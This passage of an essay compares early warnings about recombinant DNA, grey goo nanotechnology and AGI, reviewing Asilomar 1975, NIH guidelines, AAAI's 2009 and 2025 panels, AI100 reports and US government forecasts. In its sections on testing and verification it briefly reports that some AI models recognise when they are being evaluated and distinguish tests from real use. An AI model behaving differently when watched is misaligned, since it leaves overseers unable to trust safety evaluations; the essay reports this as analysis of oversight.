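Science for the People, a left-wing group that included molecular biologists, sent an open letter saying that scientists should not make these decisions without the public and asking them to continue the moratorium until the public had ways to take part. The conference never formally discussed the letter, and Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, later said that "most people just read and threw away" their copies. No member of the group attended, which seems to have been partly the group's own choice. Cobb calls the reasons complex and quotes one member who thought that sending a lone left-winger would have been "a set-up".

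Matthew Meselson of Harvard, who knew both bacterial genetics and biological weapons, was also absent. David Baltimore, another organiser, told the opening session that recombinant DNA was "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare", and then ruled the subject out of the discussion. One working group wanted the final declaration to call for a treaty against military uses, but the organisers left this out. The Soviet Union had already begun a programme to develop weapons with recombinant DNA. A call from Asilomar would probably not have stopped it, since the Soviet government went on to ignore the Biological Weapons Convention it had signed. Still, the organisers knowingly excluded what may have been the most serious danger.

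The guest list also included too few people who knew about infectious disease. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked members of one panel to raise their hands if they had experience handling organisms that could cause one. They sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. This gap probably made the later rules stricter than necessary. The narrow guest list therefore led to too much caution about laboratory accidents and almost no attention to deliberate misuse.

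### What the scientists agreed

Most participants wanted the research to resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of precaution. The main requirements for minimal-risk work included laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench. High-risk work needed air locks, showers, filtered exhaust air, and bacteria or viruses that could not spread outside the laboratory. The scientists put off a few experiments, including work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and with genes for toxins.

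Brenner's enthusiasm for using organisms that would die if they escaped changed the meeting, though the idea was not completely new. One group of scientists worked late into the night and by morning had sketched a design for a safer virus. This is some evidence against the complaint that early discussion is useless because nobody can do anything yet, though it helped that many of them built such organisms for a living.

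On the last morning the organisers presented a statement they had written overnight. Stanley Cohen, who had helped to develop gene splicing, protested that he could not vote for something without seeing the final wording. Only four or five people voted against the statement, including James Watson, who had signed the call for a moratorium, and Joshua Lederberg, who had worried about recommendations "crystallizing into legislation". The next day NIH's new advisory committee adopted it as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

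### The NIH guidelines and their relaxation

On 23 June 1976, NIH issued formal guidelines for recombinant DNA research in its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors (National Institutes of Health, 1976). Other federal agencies then adopted them for the research they funded, and most companies complied voluntarily. Members of Congress proposed going further, with a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978. These ranged from licensing laboratories to a complete moratorium, but none reached the floor of either house (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*).

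Lederberg's fear still came partly true, because the guidelines became hard to change even without a law. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, judged that they clearly needed revision within six months. The scientists at Asilomar had agreed that standards should start strict and change with the evidence. NIH had promised frequent revisions but had not written a procedure for making them. Opponents of the research argued over how officials could properly change the rules, environmental law required a long impact statement, and the environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop all such research. The guidelines stayed practically frozen for two and a half years.

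Evidence that they were too strict arrived during that time. Most laboratories used a strain of *E. coli* called K-12, and at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 specialists concluded that it was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous pathogen. Once NIH had a procedure for revision, the rules loosened quickly:

- **December 1978:** NIH exempted many experiments, lowered the precautions for others, and set out how it would make further changes.
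- **January 1980:** It relaxed the rules for some work with K-12, which about 80% of all studies used.
- **November 1980:** It lowered the required precautions again.
- **July 1981:** It exempted research with K-12 from the guidelines.
- **April 1982:** It kept the remaining rules mandatory for institutions that it funded. Baltimore and a colleague had proposed a voluntary code.

Johnson wrote that by 1982 many people believed the early estimates of risk had been exaggerated. The case can fairly be cited as evidence that early warnings produce bad rules, although the moratorium lasted only about seven months and much of the later delay came from the lack of a revision procedure, which NIH could have written in 1976. The case shows that strict early rules need not be permanent. It helped that many who wanted looser rules were eminent scientists with seats on the committee or easy access to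 it. A bad rule that burdened less influential people might have lasted longer, and the scientists' influence could have been dangerous if the hazard had been real.

### Keeping the public out

Luis Campos, a historian of science who led the planning of a fiftieth-anniversary meeting, described three ways people remember Asilomar, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. Some see it as responsible self-government, some as needless damage to science, and some as an elite trying to escape regulation.

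There is good evidence that the scientists wanted to avoid regulation. Baltimore told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1974 that the coming Asilomar meeting was a way of "avoiding governmental responses", according to GMWatch, a site that campaigns against genetic modification. *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, quotes Berg's recollection that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) describes the conference as a performance of responsibility, in which scientists announced their own restraint before anyone could impose it on them. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan suggests that the conference may have made it harder for scientists to consider the public's concerns about new technologies, according to a summary of her argument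 in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025).

People can want both safety and independence, so the scientists' motives don't settle whether the rules were good. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, remembered the conference as the start of an exceptional era for "the public discussion of science policy". Fredrickson opened the process to outsiders afterwards, and many of the scientists resented it. When the chairman of the advisory committee telephoned in December 1975 to announce that the country had its rules, Fredrickson said he wanted a public hearing on them. Three years later the committee gained 14 new members, six of whom were not biologists. But by the time outsiders could take part, the scientists had defined the problem as how to contain organisms in a laboratory.

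The best evidence of what the public would have done with an earlier say over gene splicing comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), Mayor Alfred Vellucci learned from a newspaper article in June 1976 that Harvard was planning a gene-splicing laboratory. The city council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board whose members included clerical workers, physicians, a former mayor and leaders of neighbourhood groups. In January 1977 the board accepted the research on condition that scientists followed the NIH guidelines and some extra rules. The city then banned only work that needed the highest level of containment.

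Given several months, a group made up largely of laypeople reached a conclusion fairly close to the experts'. Cambridge residents also asked about problems that had received little attention at Asilomar, such as whether laboratory waste could leak out of old wooden sewer pipes. A later incident showed that the question was sensible. In 1982 a technician at the biotechnology company Biogen poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, though the company said the organism was not dangerous.

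Companies disliked local rules at first, but some came to prefer them to uncertainty. Biogen's managers noted in 1980 that in Cambridge "the battle […] has been fought", while nobody knew what neighbouring towns would do. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, tried to locate in Somerville, which had no rules, and gave up after the town began to consider a complete ban. The area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies, and ninety of its communities had their own rules by 2024. This does not show that the rules helped, because the companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and firms in California grew quickly while trying to avoid local regulation. But the public debate evidently did not ruin the industry, though many of the scientists had feared it would.

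### Grey goo

Eric Drexler raised the nanotechnology warning in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined "assemblers", robots the size of bacteria that would build products molecule by molecule. With the right instructions, an assembler could also copy itself. If it could move around, use living matter as raw material and copy itself without limit, the copies might spread and consume the natural world. This scenario became known as "grey goo".

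Drexler raised the possibility on purpose because he feared that people would be so attracted by the benefits, such as curing cancer, that they would ignore the dangers (*You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler 2004). In 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took the worry to a much larger audience with his *Wired* article *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were especially dangerous because their products might replicate themselves and because small groups could use them. He proposed giving up some lines of research altogether.

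By June 2004 Drexler thought the scenario had become a distraction. He and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a paper arguing that nobody needed self-replicating robots to manufacture things from molecules. A factory the size of a desktop printer, with tiny robot arms fixed inside, would be simpler and more efficient. According to the press release *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), an arm pulled from such a factory would be as inert as a light bulb taken out of its socket. Runaway replicators were still physically possible, but someone would have to build them deliberately and with great difficulty. Phoenix was much more worried that people would use these factories to make enormous quantities of weapons, which could lead to an arms race or a war.

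Drexler also described how the scare had hampered debate. Swarms of "nanobugs" came to dominate the public's idea of advanced nanotechnology. Meanwhile the word "nanotechnology" spread to many fields that had almost nothing to do with his proposal. People in those fields did not want their work associated with grey goo, and he thought their efforts to distance themselves led to false denials that his original ideas were possible. The argument became polarised, and people paid less attention to strategic competition and to research on molecular manufacturing.

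This account is mostly Drexler's own testimony, and he had a personal interest because the denials were aimed at his life's work. Some of his critics had technical reasons, including the chemist Richard Smalley, who thought that assemblers could not work because of the way atoms bond. Drexler's explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the hostility came from fear of bad publicity and how much from disagreement about chemistry.

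Drexler still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits without the risks. In hindsight, though, he would have started describing desktop factories sooner and picked a duller name for the scenario. He wrote that it would have had a lower profile if people had called it "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication".

### The law of December 2003

By then the scenario had reached Congress. The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which became law on 3 December 2003, mainly set up a programme to fund research. Section 5(c) also ordered the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to study whether nanotechnology needed standards, guidelines or strategies for responsible development. The list of required topics in the U.S. Code begins with "self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices" and the release of such machines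 into nature. It also includes the enhancement of human intelligence and the use of nanotechnology "in developing artificial intelligence".

Congress ordered a separate study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible for manufacturing. On the website of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, a contributor called 2012Rocky passed on a complaint that this wording left out molecular manufacturing, the technology Drexler had proposed. Self-assembly usually means that molecules arrange themselves, as in a crystal, without a machine placing them. If the complaint was right, Congress had ordered a study of the runaway machines but not of the manufacturing method that had prompted the fear.

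The National Research Council's *Statement of Task* repeats both orders almost word for word. Despite the wording, the committee considered Drexler's kind of manufacturing in its review, *A Matter of Size*, published in 2006. It concluded that simple self-assembly worked for simple materials, but that nobody could yet reliably predict what more ambitious molecular manufacturing would achieve. It recommended experiments to find out. On responsible development, the committee concentrated on the health and environmental effects of engineered nanomaterials. It found too little data to assess them properly and called for more research. The question about AI does not seem to have led to any policy.

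Asking these questions early did little harm because Congress ordered a study instead of writing a rule. The experts could spend most of their effort on the dangers they considered real. If Congress had put the same list in a law restricting self-replicating machines, officials would have had to define and police machines that did not exist.

### Whether the scare displaced research on nanoparticles

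The more ordinary worry about nanotechnology is that very small particles may be toxic. A material that is harmless in bulk can behave differently when its particles are small enough to enter cells, and by 2003 companies were putting such particles into sunscreens and other products. People who say that discussing AGI is a distraction might expect the grey goo scare to have drawn attention away from this worry.

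Warnings about self-replicating machines are unlikely to have displaced research on nanoparticle safety in the early years, because in 1986 there was hardly any such research and few engineered nanoparticles were on the market. By 2003 the two subjects were competing for attention, but they also seem to have helped each other. That year, while newspapers were full of stories about self-replicating machines turning the world into "grey goo", the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering for a study. Their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), dealt with the machines briefly, finding no evidence that anyone would develop them in the foreseeable future, and gave far more attention to nanoparticles. The two academies recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new substances even when the same chemical was already in use, and that people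 avoid releasing them into the environment until more was known. In both Britain and America, experts responded mainly about toxicity, although governments had asked partly about dangers from science fiction.

The funding was less encouraging. If the scare helped to raise money for safety, it did not raise much in the 2003 act, which authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years. The Environmental Protection Agency's share was about $25 million, or 0.7%, while the National Science Foundation's was $1.7 billion. The EPA's share is only a rough measure of safety spending, because other agencies could also pay for toxicity research and an authorisation is only permission to spend. The act also created a centre to study nanotechnology's social, ethical and environmental effects.

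Nobody knows what governments would have spent if Drexler had never written about grey goo. People already had good reason to study carbon nanotubes because they knew what asbestos fibres could do to lungs. There is little evidence that the grey goo scare displaced toxicity research, and somewhat more that it helped bring about official reviews that then took toxicity seriously. Drexler himself complained that the scare had taken attention away from weapons and strategic competition, which are also distant and speculative dangers. A vivid story may harm discussion of less vivid speculative dangers more than it harms discussion of present ones.

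### How far the comparisons with AGI go

In 1974 biologists could already splice genes, and the experiments that worried them were months away, whereas nobody could build an assembler in 1986 and nobody has built one since. For most of the time that people have warned about AGI, it looked more like the assembler, because nobody knew how to make it. Critics could reasonably suspect that the real machine would differ from the one in the warnings, just as Drexler's factory designs differed from the assembler. If the forecasts of AGI within a few years are even roughly right, gene splicing is now the closer comparison. AI developers already have systems to study and specific experiments that they could postpone. Those forecasts are uncertain, however, and as grey goo showed, a danger can be physically possible and still depend on a design that nobody has a reason to build.

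The biologists had a great advantage because there were so few of them. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public (2025) that "a very tiny number of people" did this work in 1975, so in a way it was possible to keep it under control. Access to the tools is now so widespread that he finds it hard to imagine such a meeting again. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable AI models, which makes AI look more like biology in 1975 than biology today. But most of the biologists depended on public grants, so NIH could enforce its rules by threatening to withhold money. AI companies depend mainly on investors and customers, and a company that pauses may lose both to a rival.

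When Cambridge's restrictions threatened to delay his gene-cloning experiments, the Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, a founder of Biogen, carried them out at Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory. An AI company with data centres in several countries could move its work even more easily, unless governments agreed on common rules.

The largest difference may be how well people could test the danger. Anderson and a colleague came to Asilomar with experimental evidence that K-12 was unlikely to pass its plasmids, small rings of DNA, to other gut bacteria. Researchers could later study the risk under strict containment, though opponents sued to block one such study and lost in 1978. Each result gave NIH a reason to relax a particular rule. There was nothing to test with grey goo, so people could only argue about whether anyone would ever want to make it.

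AI developers can test their models for dangerous abilities, but Bengio and colleagues found that some models now recognise when they are being tested. Bacteria could surprise researchers, but they could not deliberately appear safe during a test. K-12 also changed little between 1975 and 1981, when NIH exempted it. A reassuring result about one AI model is much weaker evidence about a more capable model released six months later.

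## What AI researchers' own panels concluded about AGI

In February 2009, a panel of AI researchers met at Asilomar, the conference centre where biologists in 1975 had agreed on rules that a government agency adopted the next day. AAAI, the professional society, had convened the panel, with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University as chairs. The interim report that followed, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), played down the danger of losing control of AI and warned readers not to take the comparison with 1975 too far. The biologists had faced a sudden new power and an urgent decision, whereas AI's progress had been "relatively graceful", and its own researchers openly found the pace disappointing.

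Horvitz later started a study at Stanford University to continue the work left unfinished in 2009, and he hoped it would run for a hundred years. AAAI then convened another panel, which published its report in March 2025. These reports are a good record of what established AI researchers were willing to say as a group about AGI.

### How a panel reaches a verdict

The members of a professional society don't share a single opinion, so its verdict can depend on who is chosen to speak for it, what they are asked and how their answers are written up.

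Horvitz, AAAI's president in 2008, commissioned the study and co-chaired it. The panel had 25 members, whom the chairs described as leading AI researchers. The members talked by email and phone for several months, and then 19 of them met at Asilomar for two days.

Their instructions, which are still on AAAI's website, were broad. The panel was to consider the "nature and timing" of possible successes in AI, including computers that matched or surpassed people, and whether researchers needed guidelines. It was also to respond to fears about losing control of such computers and to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". That wording isn't neutral, because it implies that experts should correct some of the public's worries.

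The panel's published report was narrower than its instructions. AAAI lists one of the three subgroups as working on "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing", but the interim report gives that subgroup's subject as "Shorter-Term Challenges" and includes no date or probability for human-level AI. Horvitz and Selman wrote in August 2009 that a final report was still to come, but AAAI's page on the study links only to the chairs' report and some briefing slides. The chairs also summarized their colleagues' views with phrases such as "overall skeptical", so readers can't tell how many members disagreed.

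### What the 2009 panel concluded

The subgroup on pace and control, which David McAllester chaired, reviewed I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and the attempts to write rules of behaviour for autonomous machines. Its members thought that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists focused on utopia and catastrophe and overlooked the ordinary problems of putting AI to use. They were sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. They suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm", and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

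The same subgroup generally supported more research on ways to understand and verify how complex computer systems might behave. Some members also thought that researchers should define "intelligence explosion" better and separate its possible forms, so that they could work out how likely each was.

These recommendations seem hard to reconcile. If researchers still had to define an intelligence explosion before they could estimate its likelihood, it was too early to tell the public that the likelihood was low. Horvitz and Selman mention a "rationale" for the scientists' comfort but never explain it. The closest their report comes is the remark about disappointing progress. Still, hardly anyone in 2009 thought AGI was close. Even attendees at an AGI conference that year, presumably enthusiasts, gave a median date of 2045 for superhuman AGI.

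The subgroup on shorter-term challenges wanted AI that protected people's privacy, explained its reasoning and uncertainty, and handed control back to people smoothly. It also considered that criminals and hostile governments might one day use viruses and worms that learn about a person over a long period and then secretly act against them. The members knew of no such attack, but they recommended research on security, cryptography and intrusion detection without waiting for evidence of one.

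The ethical and legal subgroup asked who would be liable when an autonomous system caused harm that nobody had foreseen. It considered systems that might advise on medical treatment or choose targets for weapons. It also worried about machines that "appear to care and nurture" when they have no such feelings.

The attempt to reassure outsiders started badly because newspaper readers heard that scientists were worried before they could read that most of them were not. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists two early press reports, both published in July 2009, before the interim report. The *New York Times* article was headed "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", and the *New Scientist* article included the question "What's the worst that could happen?"

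### How the 2009 judgements have aged

The 2009 panel's warning about criminals has held up well. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, writes that one of the main conclusions of the latest report from Stanford's hundred-year study is that cybersecurity has become a major area of risk for the abuse of AI. The AAAI panel of 2025 gave the example of romance scammers who use AI to change their faces during video calls with their victims. Actual abuse has been more varied than the 2009 panel pictured, which was malware that studies one person over time. But the 2009 panel identified the danger years ahead and proposed defensive research that would have been worth doing whether or not AGI ever arrived.

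The panel was also right to think about machines that seem to care, because millions of people now use AI companion apps. The Stanford panel concluded in 2026 that military AI had gone from speculation to "a transformative force in active conflicts".

The panel's scepticism about loss of control is harder to judge. No AI system had escaped human control on a large scale by December 2026, but the panel set no date by which anyone could prove it wrong. The forecasting evidence on AI research fits its scepticism less well. METR estimates that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research, which is a mild form of the process Good had in mind, though still far from an explosion. A defender of the panel could fairly say that its scepticism has held up so far.

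The advice to reassure people has held up much worse, because it made sense only if there was plenty of time. The Stanford panel, part of a study that grew out of the 2009 study, says that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging".

The panel was right to identify verification as a problem, and researchers have not solved it. In the AAAI survey published in 2025, 75% of respondents to the evaluation questions agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems was holding back research. When asked for the biggest obstacle, 40% chose the lack of suitable methods and 26% chose the difficulty of seeing inside the systems. Since then, some models have learned to distinguish a test from real use. Early discussion can identify useful work, but AAAI had no budget or authority to make sure people did enough of it.

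### Selman's account of the change

About five years after the panel, its co-chair, Selman, recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for a talk, that the panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action". He wrote that warnings had come from outside the field and had sounded alarmist to people inside it. A good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, he added, because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

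His main reason was that machines were beginning to see and hear. For decades researchers had developed methods for reasoning and planning, assuming that something else would supply the perception. Selman said that even Stanley, a well-known driverless car of 2005, had driven around "blind". Once perception worked, the older methods could use what machines perceived. Companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu were also investing on an unprecedented scale.

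Selman's slides help explain how such an accomplished panel could misjudge the pace. The core ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s, but computing power and data had fallen short by several orders of magnitude, and many researchers had abandoned neural networks for other methods. The experts knew the field's past well, but many of them had stopped following the part that was about to advance rapidly. Selman still listed common sense as an open problem. His example was a sentence about a large ball that crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", where the reader has to work out which object was Styrofoam. Language models now routinely answer questions like that.

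Although the mood had changed, Selman found no consensus on what to do. He thought the biologists had an easier task in 1975 because physical containment dealt with much of their risk. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but restricting the underlying techniques would be much harder, since they also had ordinary uses in driving and trading. He preferred safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or a separate AI to monitor it while it ran.

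Not everyone on the panel changed in the same way. Andrew Ng, who had attended the Asilomar meeting, made his remark about overpopulation on Mars in 2015, around the time Selman described the new mood. He and Selman had sat through the same discussions and watched the same progress since, but they disagreed about whether the subject deserved attention at all.

### A study planned for a century

Horvitz thought the 2009 panel had raised more questions than one meeting could settle. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) set out a replacement, now known as AI100. Stanford would host it because a university seemed the most stable home. A standing committee with rotating members would recruit a new panel every five years, keep a public archive, and commission special studies in between when it saw a need.

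One of the memo's eighteen sample topics is the loss of control of AI systems. Horvitz asked whether this could happen, how it might come about and how people could make it less likely. This was more open than the 2009 advice, though some of the old attitude remained. He wrote that "anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", and asked whether fear of losing control might slow or stop important research. He also expected the harm from delays in using AI, in medicine for instance, to keep outweighing the concerns that some people had raised.

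Peter Stone of the University of Texas, another member of the 2009 panel, chaired the first AI100 panel. Its 2016 report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, considered how AI might change a typical North American city, including its transport, health care and education. The panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. That was a reasonable judgement about 2016, but the panel had chosen 2030 as its horizon, and many current forecasts put AGI before then. By choosing to write about city life, the panel largely avoided the question that now looks most important for that period.

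The 2021 panel concentrated on existing harms. Stanford HAI's *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI's promises and perils* summarises the panel's view that the field had reached a turning point and needed to pay attention to everyday applications and how people were abusing them.

The third report came out on 10 November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, describes a panel of 12 led by Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford. The panel concluded that scaling, which means building AI with ever more data and computing power, had driven the main advances of the past five years but was running into limits on both. They expected the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason. They also wrote that "this report will be out of date by the time you read it", that few people had predicted where AI would be by 2026,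 and that the next five years might be just as surprising.

That candid admission raises a problem for the study's design. Returning to the same questions every five years lets readers see how expert opinion has changed, which a single report can't do, but five years is now a very long interval. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, an automated researcher better than any human team will have been at work for about four years when the next AI100 panel reports. To report sooner, the committee would have to use its power to order special studies. AI100 also gave rise to an annual publication, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), which keeps up much better but is mainly a collection of data.

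Most of the people who sat on expert panels did not anticipate the present pace of AI progress. Shane Legg did anticipate something like it, whether or not his long-standing forecast for 2028 turns out to be right. People who work on these reports therefore go a little too far when they say, as they often do, that nobody could have seen it coming. Ray Perrault, who has co-chaired the index's steering committee since 2017, said that the pace "isn't something we could have anticipated", according to SRI, the research institute where he works.

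### The AAAI panel of 2025

Francesca Rossi of IBM, AAAI's president from 2022 to 2025, chose the members of the next AAAI panel. AAAI (2025) lists the 24 researchers she invited, seven of whom had served in 2009, including both chairs. They worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, with monthly calls and one full-day meeting. They divided AI research into 17 topics, including AGI, and small groups wrote the chapters. Yoshua Bengio and Peter Norvig were among the outside contributors to the chapter on AGI. No panel member listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

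This time the organisers also surveyed the wider AAAI community, and 475 people replied. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* and TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* report the main answers on AGI.

| Subject | Answer |
|---|---|
| Whether scaling up current approaches will produce AGI | 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely |
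| What research should put first | 77% chose AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, 23% the direct pursuit of AGI |
| AGI that a private company develops | 82% wanted public ownership or control |
| Halting AGI research until it is fully safe | 70% were opposed |

Two of these answers are ambiguous. TechSpot writes that respondents wanted AGI to be "publicly owned", while The Decoder writes "publicly controlled". Public control could mean only regulation, which is far less drastic than taking a company's system into public ownership. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*, the 70% also included people who thought nobody could enforce a halt, and they might support one that could be enforced.

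If the same people answered both questions, at least 52% of them opposed a halt and also wanted AGI to be publicly owned or controlled. AAAI summed up the mood as "a cautious yet forward-moving approach", which is mild given that most respondents would take AGI out of private hands.

### Who answered the survey

About 20% of the respondents were students. By main affiliation, 67% were in academia and 19% in corporate research, and 53% were in North America. Respondents chose whether to take part and which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. The chapter on embodied AI includes a warning about bias. The percentages in the chapter on ethics and safety, such as 58.75% and 49.38%, are consistent with about 160 respondents.

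Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reported the result on scaling as 76% of 475 respondents, but probably fewer people answered that question. If the number was also around 160, chance alone could move the figure by about seven percentage points either way, which would still leave a large majority. Self-selection is a bigger worry, because nobody knows how the people who skipped the questions would have answered.

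The sample also leaned towards people with reasons to doubt scaling. The panel noted that universities no longer develop the leading models because of their scale and cost. An academic who can't afford to train such a model has an interest in believing that the next advance will come from something other than scaling. That belief may still be right, and company leaders have the opposite interest. But a survey with more respondents from the leading laboratories might have produced a different number.

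Other reports from the same months are less independent than they appear. The Computing Community Consortium (CCC), which represents American computing researchers, held roundtables for *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025). The first were with AAAI fellows, at and just after AAAI's own conference. Any agreement between the CCC and AAAI reports about the future of the field is partly due to both organizations consulting the same community.

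### Whether scaling was a dead end

The 76% figure came from a question about method. Someone could doubt that scaling would be enough and still expect AGI soon, because researchers might find the missing ideas quickly. Newspaper readers probably took the figure as a sign that AGI was far off, especially next to TechSpot's claim that the best models' performance had "plateaued". That claim was soon out of date. Todd compared forecasts with actual progress and found that most people, including AI experts, had underestimated it.

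Whether the respondents were right depends on what counts as a current approach. If it meant training ever larger models on ever more text, the 2026 AI100 panel partly agrees with them, since it also sees that method running short of data and affordable computing power. But the respondents look too pessimistic if it included models that reason for longer before answering, which already existed when the survey went out, because much of the progress since then has come from those models. The AI100 panel lists mathematics, which people once believed AI could not do, among the fields that AI is already transforming.

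The respondents' answer to a related question has held up less well. Asked how much of a system would have to consist of symbolic techniques (explicit rules and logic rather than patterns learned from data) for it to reason at a human level, 61.8% said at least half. The advances of the following 18 months came mainly from neural networks. Those networks often use symbolic tools such as proof checkers, so the respondents may still prove partly right, but few people would describe the leading models of 2026 as half symbolic.

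Nobody can settle the main question yet, because definitions of AGI vary and the survey's respondents were not judging against an agreed test. AAAI has continued the discussion. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) introduces a series of video discussions among members of the report team. The series began in December 2025 with AGI.

### Why researchers left the subject to philosophers

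The 2025 chapter on ethics and safety gives an unusually frank explanation of the field's long silence. Its chairs, Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, recall that AI went through several "winters", when funding and respect collapsed after researchers had promised too much. Before the recent boom, even many people who worked on machine learning avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence". Researchers learned not to speculate about the future, and philosophers such as Nick Bostrom "took over this role".

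The members of the 2009 panel had seen what happened when their own field made large promises, and they were wary of futurists' utopian claims as well as their catastrophic ones. Caution about predictions protects a science from hype. But the advice to tell people that radical outcomes were unlikely was itself a prediction, and the same caution should apply to confident claims that AGI is far away.

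Leaving the subject to others hurt both sides. Philosophers had to reason about systems they weren't building, and the researchers building them could dismiss the results as uninformed. Conitzer and Russell note that even five years earlier, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of steering a leading system with instructions in plain English, which is now an ordinary technique. By 2025, some of the speculation was no longer futuristic, and leading academics had begun to sign public warnings.

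The chapter quotes Turing's 1951 warning, sets out the argument that humans could lose control of AI systems, and raises the question of what early signs would show this happening. AAAI had moved far since 2009, when its panel treated that worry mainly as a problem of public understanding.

### How much weight a panel deserves

On this record, expert panels are better at identifying particular dangers than at judging timing. The 2009 members knew how software worked, so they could describe how criminals might use it, which legal questions would follow and what needed testing. They based their judgement that nothing was urgent on a general sense of how fast the field was moving, and on that question they did no better than many outsiders. A government could reasonably have funded the research topics they listed while ignoring their advice not to worry.

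AI researchers also have standing. A legislator who would dismiss a philosopher's warning may listen to the same warning from the researchers who build the technology, particularly if it is inconvenient for them. Their reassurances carry weight too, and few legislators in 2009 would have felt able to contradict 25 leading computer scientists. AAAI has little besides this standing. Unlike the National Institutes of Health, it has no grants to withhold, so AI companies can ignore it without penalty.

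Self-interest affects what panels choose to discuss, and not only in companies. Researchers generally want research to continue, and both the 2009 report and Horvitz's memo treat public fear partly as a threat to it. Between the two AAAI panels, when public concern had grown, current and former leaders of AAAI published a letter offering "a balanced perspective" that soon turned to AI's uses in cancer screening and sorting the post. None of this shows bad faith. The 82% in favour of public ownership or control came from the same community. That position hardly suits the industry, though a mostly academic group would lose very little by it.

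Shared assumptions may be a more serious weakness than conflicts of interest, since people can declare an interest but can't easily notice an assumption that all their colleagues share. The same people keep returning to these panels. Sheila McIlraith, who was on the 2009 panel, now chairs the standing committee of AI100. Wooldridge served on AAAI's 2025 panel before leading the AI100 one, and Norvig contributed to both. AI100 does recruit sociologists, ethicists and economists as well as computer scientists, but Stanford HAI's talk notice, *Mike Wooldridge* (2026), still describes the AI100 committee as "AI insiders". Experienced people are useful because they remember what earlier panels got wrong, but a panel of their colleagues is unlikely to find the field's blind spots.

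Publishing disagreements would help with that. If the 2009 panel had published each member's estimate of when human-level AI would arrive and how likely a loss of control was, readers could have seen how firm the "overall comfort" was, and later panels could have learned whose reasoning held up. No one, including the people who took part, can check a summary of the general mood in this way.

More frequent reports would also help, since AAAI's two panels were 16 years apart and most of the change that mattered happened between them. The International AI Safety Report is already annual, and governments now have another standing source of advice in the United Nations panel whose *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) appeared in July.

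## How governments took up AGI risk, set it aside and took it up again

The White House considered AGI in 2016, seven years after AAAI's first panel suggested reassuring the public about it. Officials held five public workshops with universities and other partners, and received 161 written responses to a request for information. In October they published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council coordinates science policy across the US government, and the subcommittee that developed the report included members from the Treasury, NASA and the CIA.

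The council thought it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years. It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI (its term for AGI) was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy".

Officials sounded surer about the date than their evidence allowed. They called human-level AI very unlikely by 2036, but cited a survey by Müller and Bostrom in which half the respondents gave it at least an even chance of arriving by 2040, then 24 years away. Someone with that view would hardly call its arrival four years earlier very unlikely. The officials also mentioned in a footnote that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead had rarely done better than a coin flip, which was as good a reason to distrust their own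 forecast as to distrust the survey.

### Whether the same policies are right either way

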